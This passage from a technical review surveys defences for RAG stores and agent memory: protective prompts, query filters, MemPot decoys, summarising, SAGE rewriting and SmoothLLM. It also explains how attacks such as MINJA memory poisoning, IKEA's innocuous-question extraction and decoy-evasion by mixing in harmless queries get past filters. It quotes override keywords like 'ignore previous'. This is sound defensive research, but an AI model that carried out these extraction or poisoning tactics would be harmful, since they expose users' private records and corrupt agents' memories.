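|---|---|---|
| No protective rule | 0.082 | 0.796 |
| Refuse requests to copy | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Reject jumbled input | not tested | 0.794 |

The rule against copying nearly stopped the hand-written attack, although that attack rarely worked on these texts even without the rule. Neither rule made any real difference to MARAGE. The second rule describes MARAGE's string quite accurately, but the model still failed to apply it.

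This setting favoured the attacker, who had the model's weights and could optimise the string directly against it. Hu and colleagues also optimised strings on three open models together and tested them on other models. Depending on the model, at least one string worked for 62.5% to 100% of the texts. Those tests had no protective prompts and included no closed commercial models. All the experiments simulated RAG by pairing questions with texts from public datasets, so they don't measure extraction from an agent's memory.

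A separate filter may stop MARAGE more easily than the model under attack can, because its attack strings are jumbled text, which perplexity checks are designed to flag. Hu and colleagues suggest adding such a check and training the model to resist these strings, but they tested neither.

### Filters against memory poisoning

A filter may also stop a harmful query before the agent stores it. In the MINJA attack, the attacker sends a query with a false reason for replacing one thing with another, such as a claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's file. The attacker then resends the query with less and less of this explanation. The last version contains none of it and looks ordinary, but the agent still produces the corrupted solution and stores it, so a filter has to catch the earlier versions.

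*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* tested GPT-4o as a filter with two instructions. The targeted instruction was to flag queries suggesting that one patient's data is under another's name. The general instruction was to flag anything that might carry a risk.

| Agent | Attacks flagged (targeted) | Attacks flagged (general) | Normal queries flagged (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
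| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III data | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU data | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP (shopping) | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question-answering agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The targeted instruction caught about 97% of the attacks on the health-records agent and none of the other attacks, which used different pretexts. An operator has to know the attack already to write such an instruction. The general instruction caught some attacks on every agent, but on MIMIC-III it also flagged 68% of normal queries, which would make the agent useless. On eICU, another set of hospital records, it wrongly flagged only 6%, so an operator can't assume that a false-refusal rate measured on one hospital's queries will hold at another.

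*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tried a more elaborate system on a health-records agent. It first checks the query for odd control characters and for keywords such as "refer", "ignore previous" and "Knowledge:", a label that precedes the false explanation in the study's attack queries. Clinicians also use the word "refer" routinely. If these checks are inconclusive, a language model judges the query, and the system skips any query it considers high-risk. Later checks examine the agent's code and answer, then give each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, and only records that score high enough enter the memory.

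The test used 101 poisoning queries, with the same model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records that reached the storage check, including harmless ones. This kept out every poisoned record but left the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and 54 of them were poisoned.

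The study doesn't report how many attacks the input filter stopped on its own. The filter clearly missed some, because the 54 poisoned records contained "Knowledge:" instructions even though that label was on the keyword list. Presumably one keyword wasn't enough to make a query high-risk. The trust score also used the dataset's correct answers, which a live system wouldn't have. The study concludes that the defence measured how confident the model was, and that well-phrased attacks could make it confident.

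### Questions with nothing to detect

Extraction attacks are easiest to filter when they contain a command. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares query blocking with other defences, points out that an attacker also has to avoid triggering them. IKEA does so by never asking the system to repeat anything.

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, an attack on RAG document stores. IKEA starts with the store's general topic, such as healthcare, and has a language model list related keywords that differ from one another. It picks a keyword, asks a natural question about it and saves the answer. If a question leads to a refusal or an irrelevant answer, IKEA becomes less likely to choose similar keywords later. After a useful answer, it moves into neighbouring parts of the store by looking for a new keyword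 close to that answer but as far as possible from the question just asked. When the questions or answers start to repeat, it begins again from another keyword.

An ordinary user could plausibly have asked any one of these questions. The attack consists of asking hundreds of them and keeping the answers.

The defence tested against IKEA combined intention analysis, a keyword filter and a protective instruction. Each attack had 256 queries, and the system used Llama-3.1-8B to answer them. The table shows extraction efficiency on a store of healthcare conversations, calculated the same way as for MEXTRA.

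| Attack | No defence | Three input defences |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 0.29 | 0 |
| DGEA | 0.41 | 0 |
| Pirates of the RAG | 0.19 | 0 |
| IKEA | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The three older attacks rely on overt commands or jailbreak strings, and the defences reduced them to zero on all five stores tested. IKEA's efficiency hardly changed on any store. The largest fall was from 0.61 to 0.56, on a store of facts about Pokémon.

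IKEA extracts information more than text. On the healthcare store, the literal overlap between the answers and the original documents was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model mostly answered in its own words. If the system passes four documents to the model for each query, even an efficiency of 0.88 over 256 queries yields only about 900 documents, less than 1% of the 112,000 in the collection, though an attacker could extract more by sending more queries.

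The defences made answers worse for honest users. On the Pokémon store, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 94% to 92%, but on open questions the similarity between the system's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The experiment didn't measure the effects of the three defences separately, so the protective instruction may have caused more of the decline than the filters did.

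As with RAGCrawler, the danger is greatest for RAG systems and for chat agents that answer from their memory. An agent such as EHRAgent, which uses its records only as examples, is less exposed.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a filter that detects attacks can refuse more honest queries than hostile ones, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of the hostile queries and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would refuse 95 hostile queries and 198 honest ones.

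Hostile queries flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

Legitimate queries flagged: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

Share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 198) = 95 / 293 = 32%

The filter makes the right decision on 98% of all queries, yet about two out of three refusals go to people who did nothing wrong. In general, if π is the share of queries that are hostile, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate queries that it flags,

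share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With only 10 hostile queries in 10,000, the share of alarms that are correct falls below 5%. With 100 hostile queries, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1% for half the alarms to be correct. This is why researchers often report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal queries.

Small tests can't show whether a filter is good enough. *MEMSAD* (2026), which looks for poisoned records in agent memory, reports a false-positive rate of zero in trials of 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.4%. A query filter with a true false-positive rate of 0.4% would raise about 40 false alarms on the 9,900 legitimate queries. Tests on only 50 normal queries, as in the MINJA study, leave the true rate much less certain.

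A system doesn't have to refuse a query it flags. It could rewrite the query, as Jain and colleagues advise, or answer it without fetching any records from memory.

### Adding up suspicion over a session

The calculation treats each query separately, but a hostile user tends to send many queries. The 100 hostile queries might come from three or four people running MEXTRA with about 30 prompts each, while the 198 false alarms would be spread over many honest users. It therefore makes sense to add up suspicion across each user's queries.

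If the system acts only when a user has triggered five alarms within 30 queries, an attacker facing the same filter would usually reach five alarms after five or six queries. If false alarms were independent, an honest user would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of triggering five in 30. The real chance is higher, because a clinician whose work is unusual by the filter's measure will trigger it repeatedly. The attacker also gets a few queries answered before the system acts.

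Adding up alarms helps only if the individual queries differ at least slightly from normal ones. Wang, Qu and colleagues trained a detector on whole sequences of queries, taken from three attacks and from people using RAG systems. It recognised DGEA and RAG-Thief perfectly. It did much worse against IKEA, whose question sequences evidently resemble those of someone reading up on a subject. It caught only 3% of IKEA attacks when it wrongly flagged 1% of normal use, and 24% when it wrongly flagged 10%.

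### Decoy records

MemPot is meant to widen the difference between attackers and honest users by changing the memory itself. It plants decoy records that an attacker's queries are more likely to retrieve than an honest user's, then monitors who retrieves them. Security engineers call such decoys honeypots. *Let Them Steal* (2026) explains that network security has long used them to draw attackers towards false targets instead of blocking them.

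Wang, Zhai and colleagues start with sample attack queries, which an operator might find in old logs. They train a small model to imitate the attacker's searches and use a language model to simulate honest users' queries. An optimiser then positions the decoys in the embedding space so that the imitation attacker retrieves them often and the simulated users rarely do. A language model writes a text for each position. Texts score higher if they are readable, supported by safe background facts and unlike any real record, so retrieving one should not harm an honest user.

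To decide when to block someone, MemPot uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for reaching a decision from as few observations as possible. After each query, the test asks how much more likely the search result Oₜ would be if the user were an attacker than if the user were honest. It multiplies these ratios together:

Rₙ = f₁(O₁)/f₀(O₁) × f₁(O₂)/f₀(O₂) × … × f₁(Oₙ)/f₀(Oₙ)

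Here f₁ is the probability of a result for an attacker and f₀ is the probability for an honest user. The test classifies the user as an attacker when Rₙ reaches A = (1 − β)/α, and as honest when Rₙ falls to B = β/(1 − α). The operator chooses α, the acceptable chance of classifying an honest user as an attacker, and β, the acceptable chance of classifying an attacker as honest. MemPot's experiments set both to 0.1, so A is 9 and B is 1/9.

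As an invented example, suppose 40% of an attacker's queries retrieve a decoy, compared with 5% of an honest user's. A query that retrieves a decoy multiplies R by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. If a user's first query retrieves a decoy, the second doesn't and the third does, R goes from 8 to about 5 to about 40, and the system blocks the user at the third query. A user who retrieves no decoys reaches the "honest" limit after five queries.

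These probabilities are unknown in practice, so by default MemPot replaces each ratio with the number of decoys retrieved divided by the number of real records retrieved, after adding a small constant to both. If a search returns four records, two decoys give a ratio of 1, which counts as neutral, and one decoy counts in the user's favour. This score is workable but isn't a true likelihood ratio. Wald's guarantees about α and β therefore don't automatically apply, and the measured results are better evidence of how well the method works.

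Wang, Zhai and colleagues ran attacks of 64 queries on the memories of EHRAgent and RAP, and on two RAG document stores. Each agent memory held 300 records, with decoys added at a rate of 4%. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of normal use. The MEXTRA rows give the range across three versions of the attack.

| Attack and target | ControlNet | Language-model detector | MemPot |
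|---|---|---|---|
| MEXTRA on EHRAgent's memory | 0–2 | 0 | 81–97 |
| MEXTRA on RAP's memory | 0–2 | 2–30 | 94–100 |
| IKEA on EHRAgent's memory | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| IKEA on RAP's memory | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| IKEA on medical documents | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| IKEA on Pokémon documents | 2 | 0 | 67 |
| RAG-Thief on medical documents | 100 | 100 | 96 |

The ordinary filters did very badly against MEXTRA, even though its prompts contain a command. Wang, Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the filters judging each query alone. MEXTRA's aligner may also have helped the attack by making the command look like part of the agent's normal work. A filter that stops attacks on a document store may therefore do almost nothing to protect an agent's memory.

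Part of MemPot's advantage comes from combining evidence over many queries, which the two filters don't do. A fairer comparison is with a sequential detector that has no decoys. On the agents' memories, that detector recognised only 6% to 20% of MEXTRA attacks at the same false-positive rate, so the decoys account for most of the gain. It also needed an average of 12 to 42 queries to detect an attack on agent memory, compared with 1 to 8 for MemPot.

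Decoys probably work particularly well against MEXTRA. Its prompts resemble one another and keep retrieving the same records, so a few well-placed decoys will be retrieved repeatedly. IKEA spreads its questions over a document store much as honest users do, which may explain why MemPot caught fewer than half of its attacks on the medical documents. Allowing 10% false positives raised the detection rate to 91%, but few operators could accept so many false alarms.

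The decoys had little effect on ordinary tasks. RAP's success rate on shopping tasks fell from 44.6% to 43.8%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Pokémon stayed at 98%. The test adds no measurable delay, because it only counts records the search has already returned.

The protection is less certain against an unfamiliar attack. MemPot was trained on 256 samples from each attack, and the experiments assume that attackers don't know about the decoys. An attacker who did know could lower the score by mixing in harmless queries. In the invented example above, five queries without a decoy more than cancel one with a decoy, so the attack would need about six times as many queries. The honest users were largely simulated, so real clinicians or shoppers might retrieve decoys more often.

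The test also depends on identifying which queries come from the same person. On EHRAgent, MemPot took seven or eight queries on average to detect two of the three versions of MEXTRA. An attacker who sent three prompts from each of ten accounts would have a good chance of finishing all 30 before the system blocked many of the accounts.

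## Summarising records before the model reads them

Summarising changes the retrieved records (step h in the memory cycle) and leaves the user's query alone, so it can still help after an attacker has got past an intent filter.

A system can summarise a record when storing it or after retrieving it. A summary written after retrieval can fit the current query closely, which makes it more useful but also gives whoever wrote the query some control over its contents.

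### Summarising after retrieval

The agent searches its memory as usual. The system then sends each retrieved record, together with the user's query, to a separate language model and asks it to keep only what bears on the query. If nothing in the record does, that model returns a fixed marker and the system drops the record. The remaining summaries go into the prompt in place of the records. In symbols, if z is the summarising model and r is a retrieved record,

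h(E(q, M)) = {z(q, r) : r is in E(q, M) and z(q, r) is not empty}

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a version of this defence that takes less compute, in which the answering model reads the full records and is told to summarise them.

An extractive summary copies the relevant parts of the record word for word and leaves out the rest. An abstractive summary states the relevant content in new words. Here is an invented record to show the difference. A doctor once asked the hospital's agent:

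"How many patients on warfarin came back within 30 days? Leave out Elsie Hart, 81, who was in for a planned hip operation."

The agent solved this with a short program that matches prescriptions to admissions, compares the dates and skips Hart's patient number. The table shows what each kind of summary might contain when other people's queries retrieve this record.

| New query | Extractive summary | Abstractive summary |
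|---|---|---|
| How many patients on apixaban came back within 60 days? | "How many patients on warfarin came back within 30 days?", then the program as written | An earlier request counted early readmissions for one drug by matching prescriptions to admissions and comparing dates. |
| What was Elsie Hart in hospital for? | "Elsie Hart, 81, who was in for a planned hip operation" | Elsie Hart, aged 81, had a planned hip operation. |
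| Which wards have a coffee machine? | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |

For the honest query in the first row, both summaries leave out Hart's name and operation. The extractive one still contains her patient number because it keeps the program intact. In the second row, both summaries contain exactly what the attacker asked for.

### Results on document stores

Later work credits Zeng and colleagues with proposing summaries as a defence against extraction. They tested the idea on RAG document stores, with Llama2-7b-Chat as the answering model and two documents per query. Each count in the table comes from 250 attack queries.

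| Attack and store | What the figures count | No summary | Extractive | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, medical dialogues | Queries that led to word-for-word copying | 107 | 59 | 46 |
| Untargeted, company emails | Queries that led to word-for-word copying | 110 | 84 | 64 |
| Targeted, medical dialogues | Dialogue passages about the chosen diseases | 89 | 42 | 41 |
| Targeted, company emails | Personal details, such as phone numbers | 12 | 11 | 12 |

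Abstractive summaries reduced copying under untargeted attacks by 57% on the medical store and 42% on the emails. Zeng and colleagues explain that the summaries were shorter and left out irrelevant text, so the model had less to reproduce.

They write that summarising had a limited effect on targeted attacks, and that the number of personal details extracted from the emails rose. Their counts don't show a rise, and 12 details are too few to support a conclusion either way. On the medical store, the count fell by more than half. However, a passage counted as extracted only if the model copied a stretch of the original text, so a summary that gives a patient's diagnosis in fewer words would lower the count without hiding the diagnosis.

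The extractive and abstractive summaries came from nearly identical instructions. Both told the summarising model to extract the relevant parts unchanged, but only the extractive instruction added a reminder not to edit them. An instruction to use new wording might reduce copying further.

Untargeted attacks still worked, which is a little surprising. Their information part is a random passage from the web, so a good summarising model should usually find nothing relevant to it in a medical dialogue. A likely reason is that the summarising model received the whole query, including the command part, and a command that asks for everything makes the whole record relevant. The summarising model reads hostile text next to the full record, as the answering model did before summarising was added. An operator could reduce this risk by having a rewriting model remove the command before the summarising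 model receives the query.

In *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also measure the effect of summarising, comparing it with their own output-side defence, which adds random noise to the model's choice of each word. They ran 250 extraction queries against each of three RAG stores, with three documents per query and two small open models. The table counts the stored documents from which the model copied text word for word.

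| Store | Model | No defence | Summaries | Noise while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic (medical) | Pythia-6.9B | 167 | 120 | 107 |
| HealthCareMagic (medical) | Llama2-7B | 167 | 140 | 120 |
| iCliniq (medical) | Pythia-6.9B | 99 | 86 | 76 |
| iCliniq (medical) | Llama2-7B | 173 | 104 | 85 |
| Enron (emails) | Pythia-6.9B | 117 | 115 | 110 |
| Enron (emails) | Llama2-7B | 226 | 170 | 158 |

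Summaries reduced the number of exposed documents by 2% to 40%. The experiment also tested a limit on how dissimilar a retrieved document could be and a version of the noise that treated every word alike. Summaries left more documents exposed than the other three defences in all six comparisons, though often by a small margin.

These figures need some caution. The same results list 264 and 305 queries that led to copying, but there were 250 queries in total, so that column must count something else. The document counts, at least, do not exceed the possible maximum.

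### What summaries cost in answer quality

Wang, Huang and colleagues measured usefulness only by the perplexity of the output, which doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. With summaries, Pythia's perplexity rose from 10.9 to 12.1 on HealthCareMagic and fell from 39.0 to 27.4 on the emails.

Zeng and colleagues compared the system's answers with the real doctors' replies, using ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.391 with full documents, 0.128 with extractive summaries and 0.129 with abstractive ones. With no retrieval at all it was 0.100. The share of retrieval's benefit that abstractive summaries removed was therefore

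(0.391 − 0.129) / (0.391 − 0.100) = 0.262 / 0.291 = 90%

Judged by ROUGE-L, the operator could have switched retrieval off, lost only slightly more quality and leaked nothing. ROUGE-L is harsh because it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, and a newer summarising model would probably keep more of what matters. Still, halving the copying looks much less attractive if the summarised records are no longer useful.

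Summarising also delays the answer, because the system has to finish the summaries before the answering model can begin. Each retrieved record needs an extra model call, which the operator pays for. The system can make these calls in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

### How a targeted query steers the summary

*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found a case in which summaries could increase the privacy risk. Graph RAG first turns its documents into a graph. A language model lists the entities in the documents, such as people and diseases, notes how they are related and writes a description of each. A query then retrieves parts of this graph along with some of the original text.

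They built their graph from 5,000 medical dialogues and used Qwen-Turbo to answer 250 queries per attack. The attack queries included a command to output every retrieved entity and relationship with its full description. Against untargeted attacks, both kinds of summary reduced the share of entities and relationships that leaked, and abstractive summaries reduced it more. Against targeted attacks, neither kind reduced leakage of the targeted information, and leakage of related entities and relationships sometimes rose.

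Liu and colleagues attribute this to the summarising model's instructions, which are to keep whatever is most relevant to the query. The attacker writes that query, so if it asks about one patient's illness, the model is least likely to drop the illness. Summarising also removes the surrounding text, so the private fact makes up more of what the answering model reads.

Summarising could make a particular sentence more likely to leak, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the retrieved text is 1,000 words long and a model under attack typically repeats about 300 of them. Any given sentence then has roughly a 30% chance of appearing in the answer. If a summary cuts the text to 200 words but keeps that sentence, the model can repeat the whole summary, and the sentence almost certainly leaks even though the total leaked text falls from 300 words to 200. Sentences that the summary leaves out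 can't leak.

The evidence that summarising increases leakage is thin and comes from one model and one medical dataset. The main leakage measure is also a percentage of the items retrieved. If it was calculated from the items left after summarising, it could rise just because the summary had removed other items. The explanation for why summaries fail against targeted attacks is more convincing than this evidence.

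The same reasoning applies to attacks that contain no command. IKEA and RAGCrawler use ordinary questions, so a summary with enough detail to answer an honest user will also answer the attacker. Membership inference that asks about a date or place should also still work, because the summary will keep that detail if the query mentions it.

An operator could tell the summarising model to omit names, contact details and patient numbers even when the user asks for them. This would combine summarising with masking, and it would have the same weakness as masking, because the model has to recognise every private detail. The other option is to write the summary before the attacker sends a query.

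### Summarising when the agent stores a memory

Many chat agents already summarise what they store, to save space and keep old conversations searchable. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other questions, whether this also protects privacy. Unlike the work on summaries after retrieval, this study measured leakage from an agent's memory. Each memory held one invented user's conversation history, so an attacker would need access to that user's agent.

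The agent stored its history as the user's unedited messages, a list of key personal facts from each session, or a single sentence per session.

To measure extraction, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted secrets in the histories. Each secret was a sentence giving a "private session token", followed by a random code made of letters, a colour and digits. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model could hardly produce the right one by guessing or from its training data. They then asked for the code directly, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and tried a fake debugging instruction. The extraction rate is the share of planted codes that appear exactly in the agent's responses:

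extraction rate = (1/|C|) · Σ (1 if code cᵢ appears in response rᵢ, otherwise 0)

where C is the set of planted codes.

The measure of usefulness was personalisation recall, the share of questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the expected answer, or if it contained all the important words. The questions came from LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two benchmarks of memory over many conversations. The table shows percentages averaged over several values of k.

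| Model and benchmark | Recall: full messages | Recall: key facts | Recall: one sentence | Extraction: full messages | Extraction: key facts | Extraction: one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, LongMemEval | 57 | 52 | 50 | 73 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LongMemEval | 59 | 54 | 52 | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongMemEval | 63 | 51 | 48 | 68 | 24 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, LoCoMo | 26 | 22 | 22 | 82 | 30 | 21 |

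The first two rows use 500 histories each, the third uses 100 and the last uses 50. Storing key facts reduced extraction by about 60% and recall by about 5 percentage points for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini. Llama's recall fell by 12 points, which the study attributes partly to its smaller set of histories.

Shortening summaries from key facts to one sentence almost eliminated extraction with GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed it with Gemma, whose one-sentence summaries evidently still included many of the codes. A shorter summary is therefore not necessarily safer, and an operator should check what the chosen model keeps.

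Summaries also changed the effect of retrieval depth (k). When Gemma's agent stored full messages, raising k from 1 to 6 increased recall from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to 90%. With summaries, extraction on LongMemEval stayed about the same at every k. Retrieving more summaries can't recover the code if the stored summaries don't contain it.

That result is limited because those histories contained at most six sessions. On LoCoMo, whose histories have 19 to 32 sessions, extraction from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as k increased, then levelled off. Only the one-sentence summaries kept the rate roughly constant up to k = 32.

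### Secret codes and ordinary private facts

A random code makes leakage easy to measure, but it is an unusual kind of secret. A summary of key personal facts can reasonably omit a meaningless string, but it would usually include a diagnosis, a divorce or a debt, because a helpful agent should remember these. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the codes make the test less realistic.

Personalisation recall, the chance that the agent correctly answers a question about its user, also measures leakage when the person asking is an intruder. It fell only slightly with summaries, which suggests that the agent would tell an intruder almost as much about the user's life as it would without them.

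A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the expected answers into individual facts and marked whether each could be reworded or needed an exact string. For Gemma, recall of facts that could be reworded went from about 44% to 43% when the agent stored summaries. Recall of exact strings fell from 40% with full messages to 37% with key facts and 32% with one sentence. Summaries at storage thus protect account numbers and access keys better than medical history.

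They do have an advantage over summaries written after retrieval. The summarising model works before the attacker has asked anything, so a targeted query can't steer what it keeps. It could do more for privacy if the operator told it which kinds of fact to leave out, but the agent would then forget those facts for its rightful user as well. (Summarising outside material can also make untrusted text look like the agent's own notes, which is a separate danger.)

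### Copies that survive deletion

Many systems keep the original messages as well as the summaries, so information that a user asks the agent to forget may exist in several places. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 histories by deleting a planted code in different ways and then repeating the attack.

Deleting the code only from the original messages left it in any summary that already contained it. With key-fact summaries, the attack still recovered the code in about 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's rate was the same as with no deletion.

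Three other methods reduced recovery to zero. The system could write a new summary from the cleaned messages, remove the code from every copy and drop any item left empty, or replace the code everywhere with a marker showing that something was deleted. All three also recalculated the embeddings of the changed text. Any of them worked as long as it covered the summaries.

Doing this requires a record of which summaries came from which messages. Writing a new summary also requires the original messages, so an operator who has discarded them for privacy must edit or delete the old summary instead.

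Ordinary facts would be harder to delete than the planted codes. A program can find every exact copy of a random string, but a summary can reveal a fact without stating it. If a user asks the agent to forget a pregnancy, for example, the summary might mention only a due date or a search for a cot. The study notes that the test's 100% success rate doesn't extend to such cases.

### Rewriting a whole store in advance

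A more thorough approach replaces every document with a new one before deployment. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAGE, a method that does this for RAG document stores. SAGE produces rewrites more than summaries. On a store with personal details mixed into encyclopaedia text, the average document shrank only from 278 tokens to 224.

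SAGE first shows a language model a few documents and asks which attributes matter most in the collection. For medical dialogues, the default was five attributes about the patient and five about the doctor. A model then notes the key information under each attribute for each document. Another model writes a new document from those notes without seeing the original, so it has no original sentences to copy.

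The notes may still contain private details, so two more models check and revise the result. One compares the new document with the original, looks for anything that could identify a person and suggests changes, which the other makes. They repeat this until the checking model accepts the document. The study reports an average of about four iterations, but also that one round of refinement is usually enough.

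Having a model rewrite the whole document can deal with details that masking would miss. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a person who mentions leaving the oncology department of a named hospital and says that chemotherapy is going well. The message contains no personal name, phone number or address to mask, but it could still reveal a particular person's cancer treatment. The rewrite can describe the hospital more vaguely.

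They attacked the rewritten stores with 250 queries per test and one document per query. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, with ten or more matching tokens counted as copying.

| Stored text | Medical dialogues copied, untargeted attack | Medical passages extracted, targeted attack | Personal details extracted from the mixed store, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 75 | 167 |
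| Simple paraphrase | 33 | 42 | 28 |
| SAGE before the privacy check | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| SAGE after the privacy check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Writing from notes removed most of the leakage, and the privacy check removed the rest. Simple paraphrasing was much less reliable. When Llama-3-8B answered the queries, paraphrasing the medical store increased the number of extracted passages from 7 to 17.

The zeros in the two medical columns mean that the model didn't copy the original text. An attacker may still have learned something about the patients, because the rewritten dialogue describes someone's symptoms and treatment. If the checking model overlooks a rare combination of age, illness and town, a reader might still recognise the person. Zeng and colleagues also point out that SAGE has no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect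 the output.

SAGE seems to keep documents useful, but the tests are weak. On the medical store, ROUGE-L was 0.077 without retrieval, 0.079 with the original documents and 0.094 with SAGE's versions. Since the originals hardly helped, we can't tell whether the rewrites preserved what was helpful in them. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up, as ROUGE-L was 0.391 with the original documents in Zeng and colleagues' earlier test of summaries, which used the same kind of medical dialogues. General-knowledge questions are a better test because retrieval made a difference there. On Natural Questions, ROUGE-L rose from 0.014 without retrieval to 0.032 with either the originals or SAGE's versions. On CuratedTrec, it was 0.032 with the originals and 0.027 with SAGE's versions.

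The results depend heavily on the model used. When Llama-3-8B extracted the notes or wrote the documents, the targeted attack obtained nothing, but the answers were worse than with no retrieval because the rewritten documents had lost the useful information along with the private details.

### Cost of rewriting and comparison with VAGUE-GATE

VAGUE-GATE is a related method that works after retrieval. It finds the sensitive content in each retrieved passage and paraphrases only that. The store therefore needs no preparation, but the method adds work to every query.

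*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests both methods in an appendix, using stores of Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. It measures how close the system's output is in meaning to the retrieved documents, averaged over all the benchmark's attacks. SAGE reduced this score to 53.1 out of 100, the best result among the defences compared. VAGUE-GATE gave only moderate protection. The paper attributes this to the unchanged text around each sensitive item, which keeps the passage close to its original meaning.

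A score of 53.1 is far from SAGE's near-zero results in its own tests. The difference comes partly from the measure, since the earlier tests looked for copied words and this one looks for similar meaning. A rewrite that is still useful has to keep some of the meaning. Wizards and Pokémon are also odd subjects for testing protection of personal data, and the benchmark used those two stores only because rewriting the larger ones would have cost too much. It gives these estimates for SAGE:

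| Store | Documents | Tokens processed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 112,000 | 856 million | $217 | More than 10 days |
| Enron | 517,000 | 22.6 billion | $6,097 | More than 10 days |
| Harry Potter | 26,000 | 137 million | $34 | About 30 hours |
| Pokémon | 1,300 | 6.6 million | $1.60 | About 2 hours |

For a company that holds half a million private emails, $6,097 is not a large sum. It comes to about 1.2 cents per email, and the medical dialogues cost about 0.2 cents each. The benchmark paper still describes such costs as a barrier to large-scale use. Time may be the greater obstacle, but SAGE can process each document separately once it has chosen the attributes, so an operator could handle many at once.

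An agent's memory may be far smaller than these stores. The memories that MEXTRA attacked held 200 records, which would cost between 40 cents and $2.40 to rewrite at the same rates. Because the memory keeps growing, the agent would have to rewrite each new record as it arrives. Rewriting took about four to six seconds per document on the two smaller stores, and an agent could do it in the background after finishing the user's task.

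### Records that agents use as worked examples

SAGE and the other methods preserve the main facts of a text, which suits a system that answers questions. But EHRAgent uses its records as code examples. A summary that explains the method correctly may still omit a database column's name, and the program the agent writes from it will then fail. The shopping agent RAP has a similar problem. Its examples show which searches and clicks completed a purchase, and a summary might leave out a necessary click.

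None of the tests by Zeng, Liu, Wang, Chen and their colleagues measures this drawback. They all used document stores or chat histories and scored text answers. The closest evidence comes from the deployment-time study, where recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%. This suggests that code and identifiers would be affected more than general facts, but it doesn't show how often an agent's program would stop working.

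Summarising the query in each record but keeping the structure of its program may avoid much of the damage. MEXTRA extracts the old queries, so the system could replace "How many patients on warfarin came back within 30 days? Leave out Elsie Hart…" with "Count early readmissions for a given drug, with exclusions". It would still have to remove the patient number from the code, but a typed placeholder could take its place. Unlike MemPrivacy, the system would never have to restore the original value, because the new query supplies its own drug and patients.

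Changing the stored queries would affect the search, particularly for EHRAgent, which compares queries by edit distance. An agent could avoid this by following SAGE's original design, which searches the original documents but passes on the rewritten versions. The agent would search the old queries as users typed them and show the model only the general versions. The private text would remain in the store, so a deletion request would have to cover both versions.

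Researchers could test summarising by running an agent's usual tasks with full records, with summaries and with no memory, then attacking the first two versions with MEXTRA and counting the extracted queries. The run with no memory is essential because, if the agent does no better with summaries than with no records, the operator could protect the old queries completely by turning retrieval off.

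## Shuffling and randomly altering inputs

A system can also alter its inputs at random, without interpreting them. One method makes several copies of the user's query, changes a few characters in each and uses the majority result. Another reorders the retrieved records instead, or changes the model so that their order matters less.

None of the studies below tested shuffling or random alteration on an agent's memory. The evidence on altered copies comes from jailbreaks of chat models, and the evidence on order comes from RAG systems and a recommender system. Any conclusions about memory extraction are therefore partly inferred.

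### How SmoothLLM works

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of altered copies as a defence against jailbreaks. The method exploits a weakness in GCG, the gibberish-string attack that Jain and colleagues had tried to break by paraphrasing. Randomly changing 10% of the string's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the query and alters q% of the characters in each one. It can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite a continuous patch of text. The alterations can fall anywhere in the query, because the system doesn't know where an attack string might be. The model answers every copy, and a judge J gives each answer Rⱼ a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. The vote is

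V = 1 if (1/N) · Σ J(Rⱼ) > 1/2, otherwise 0

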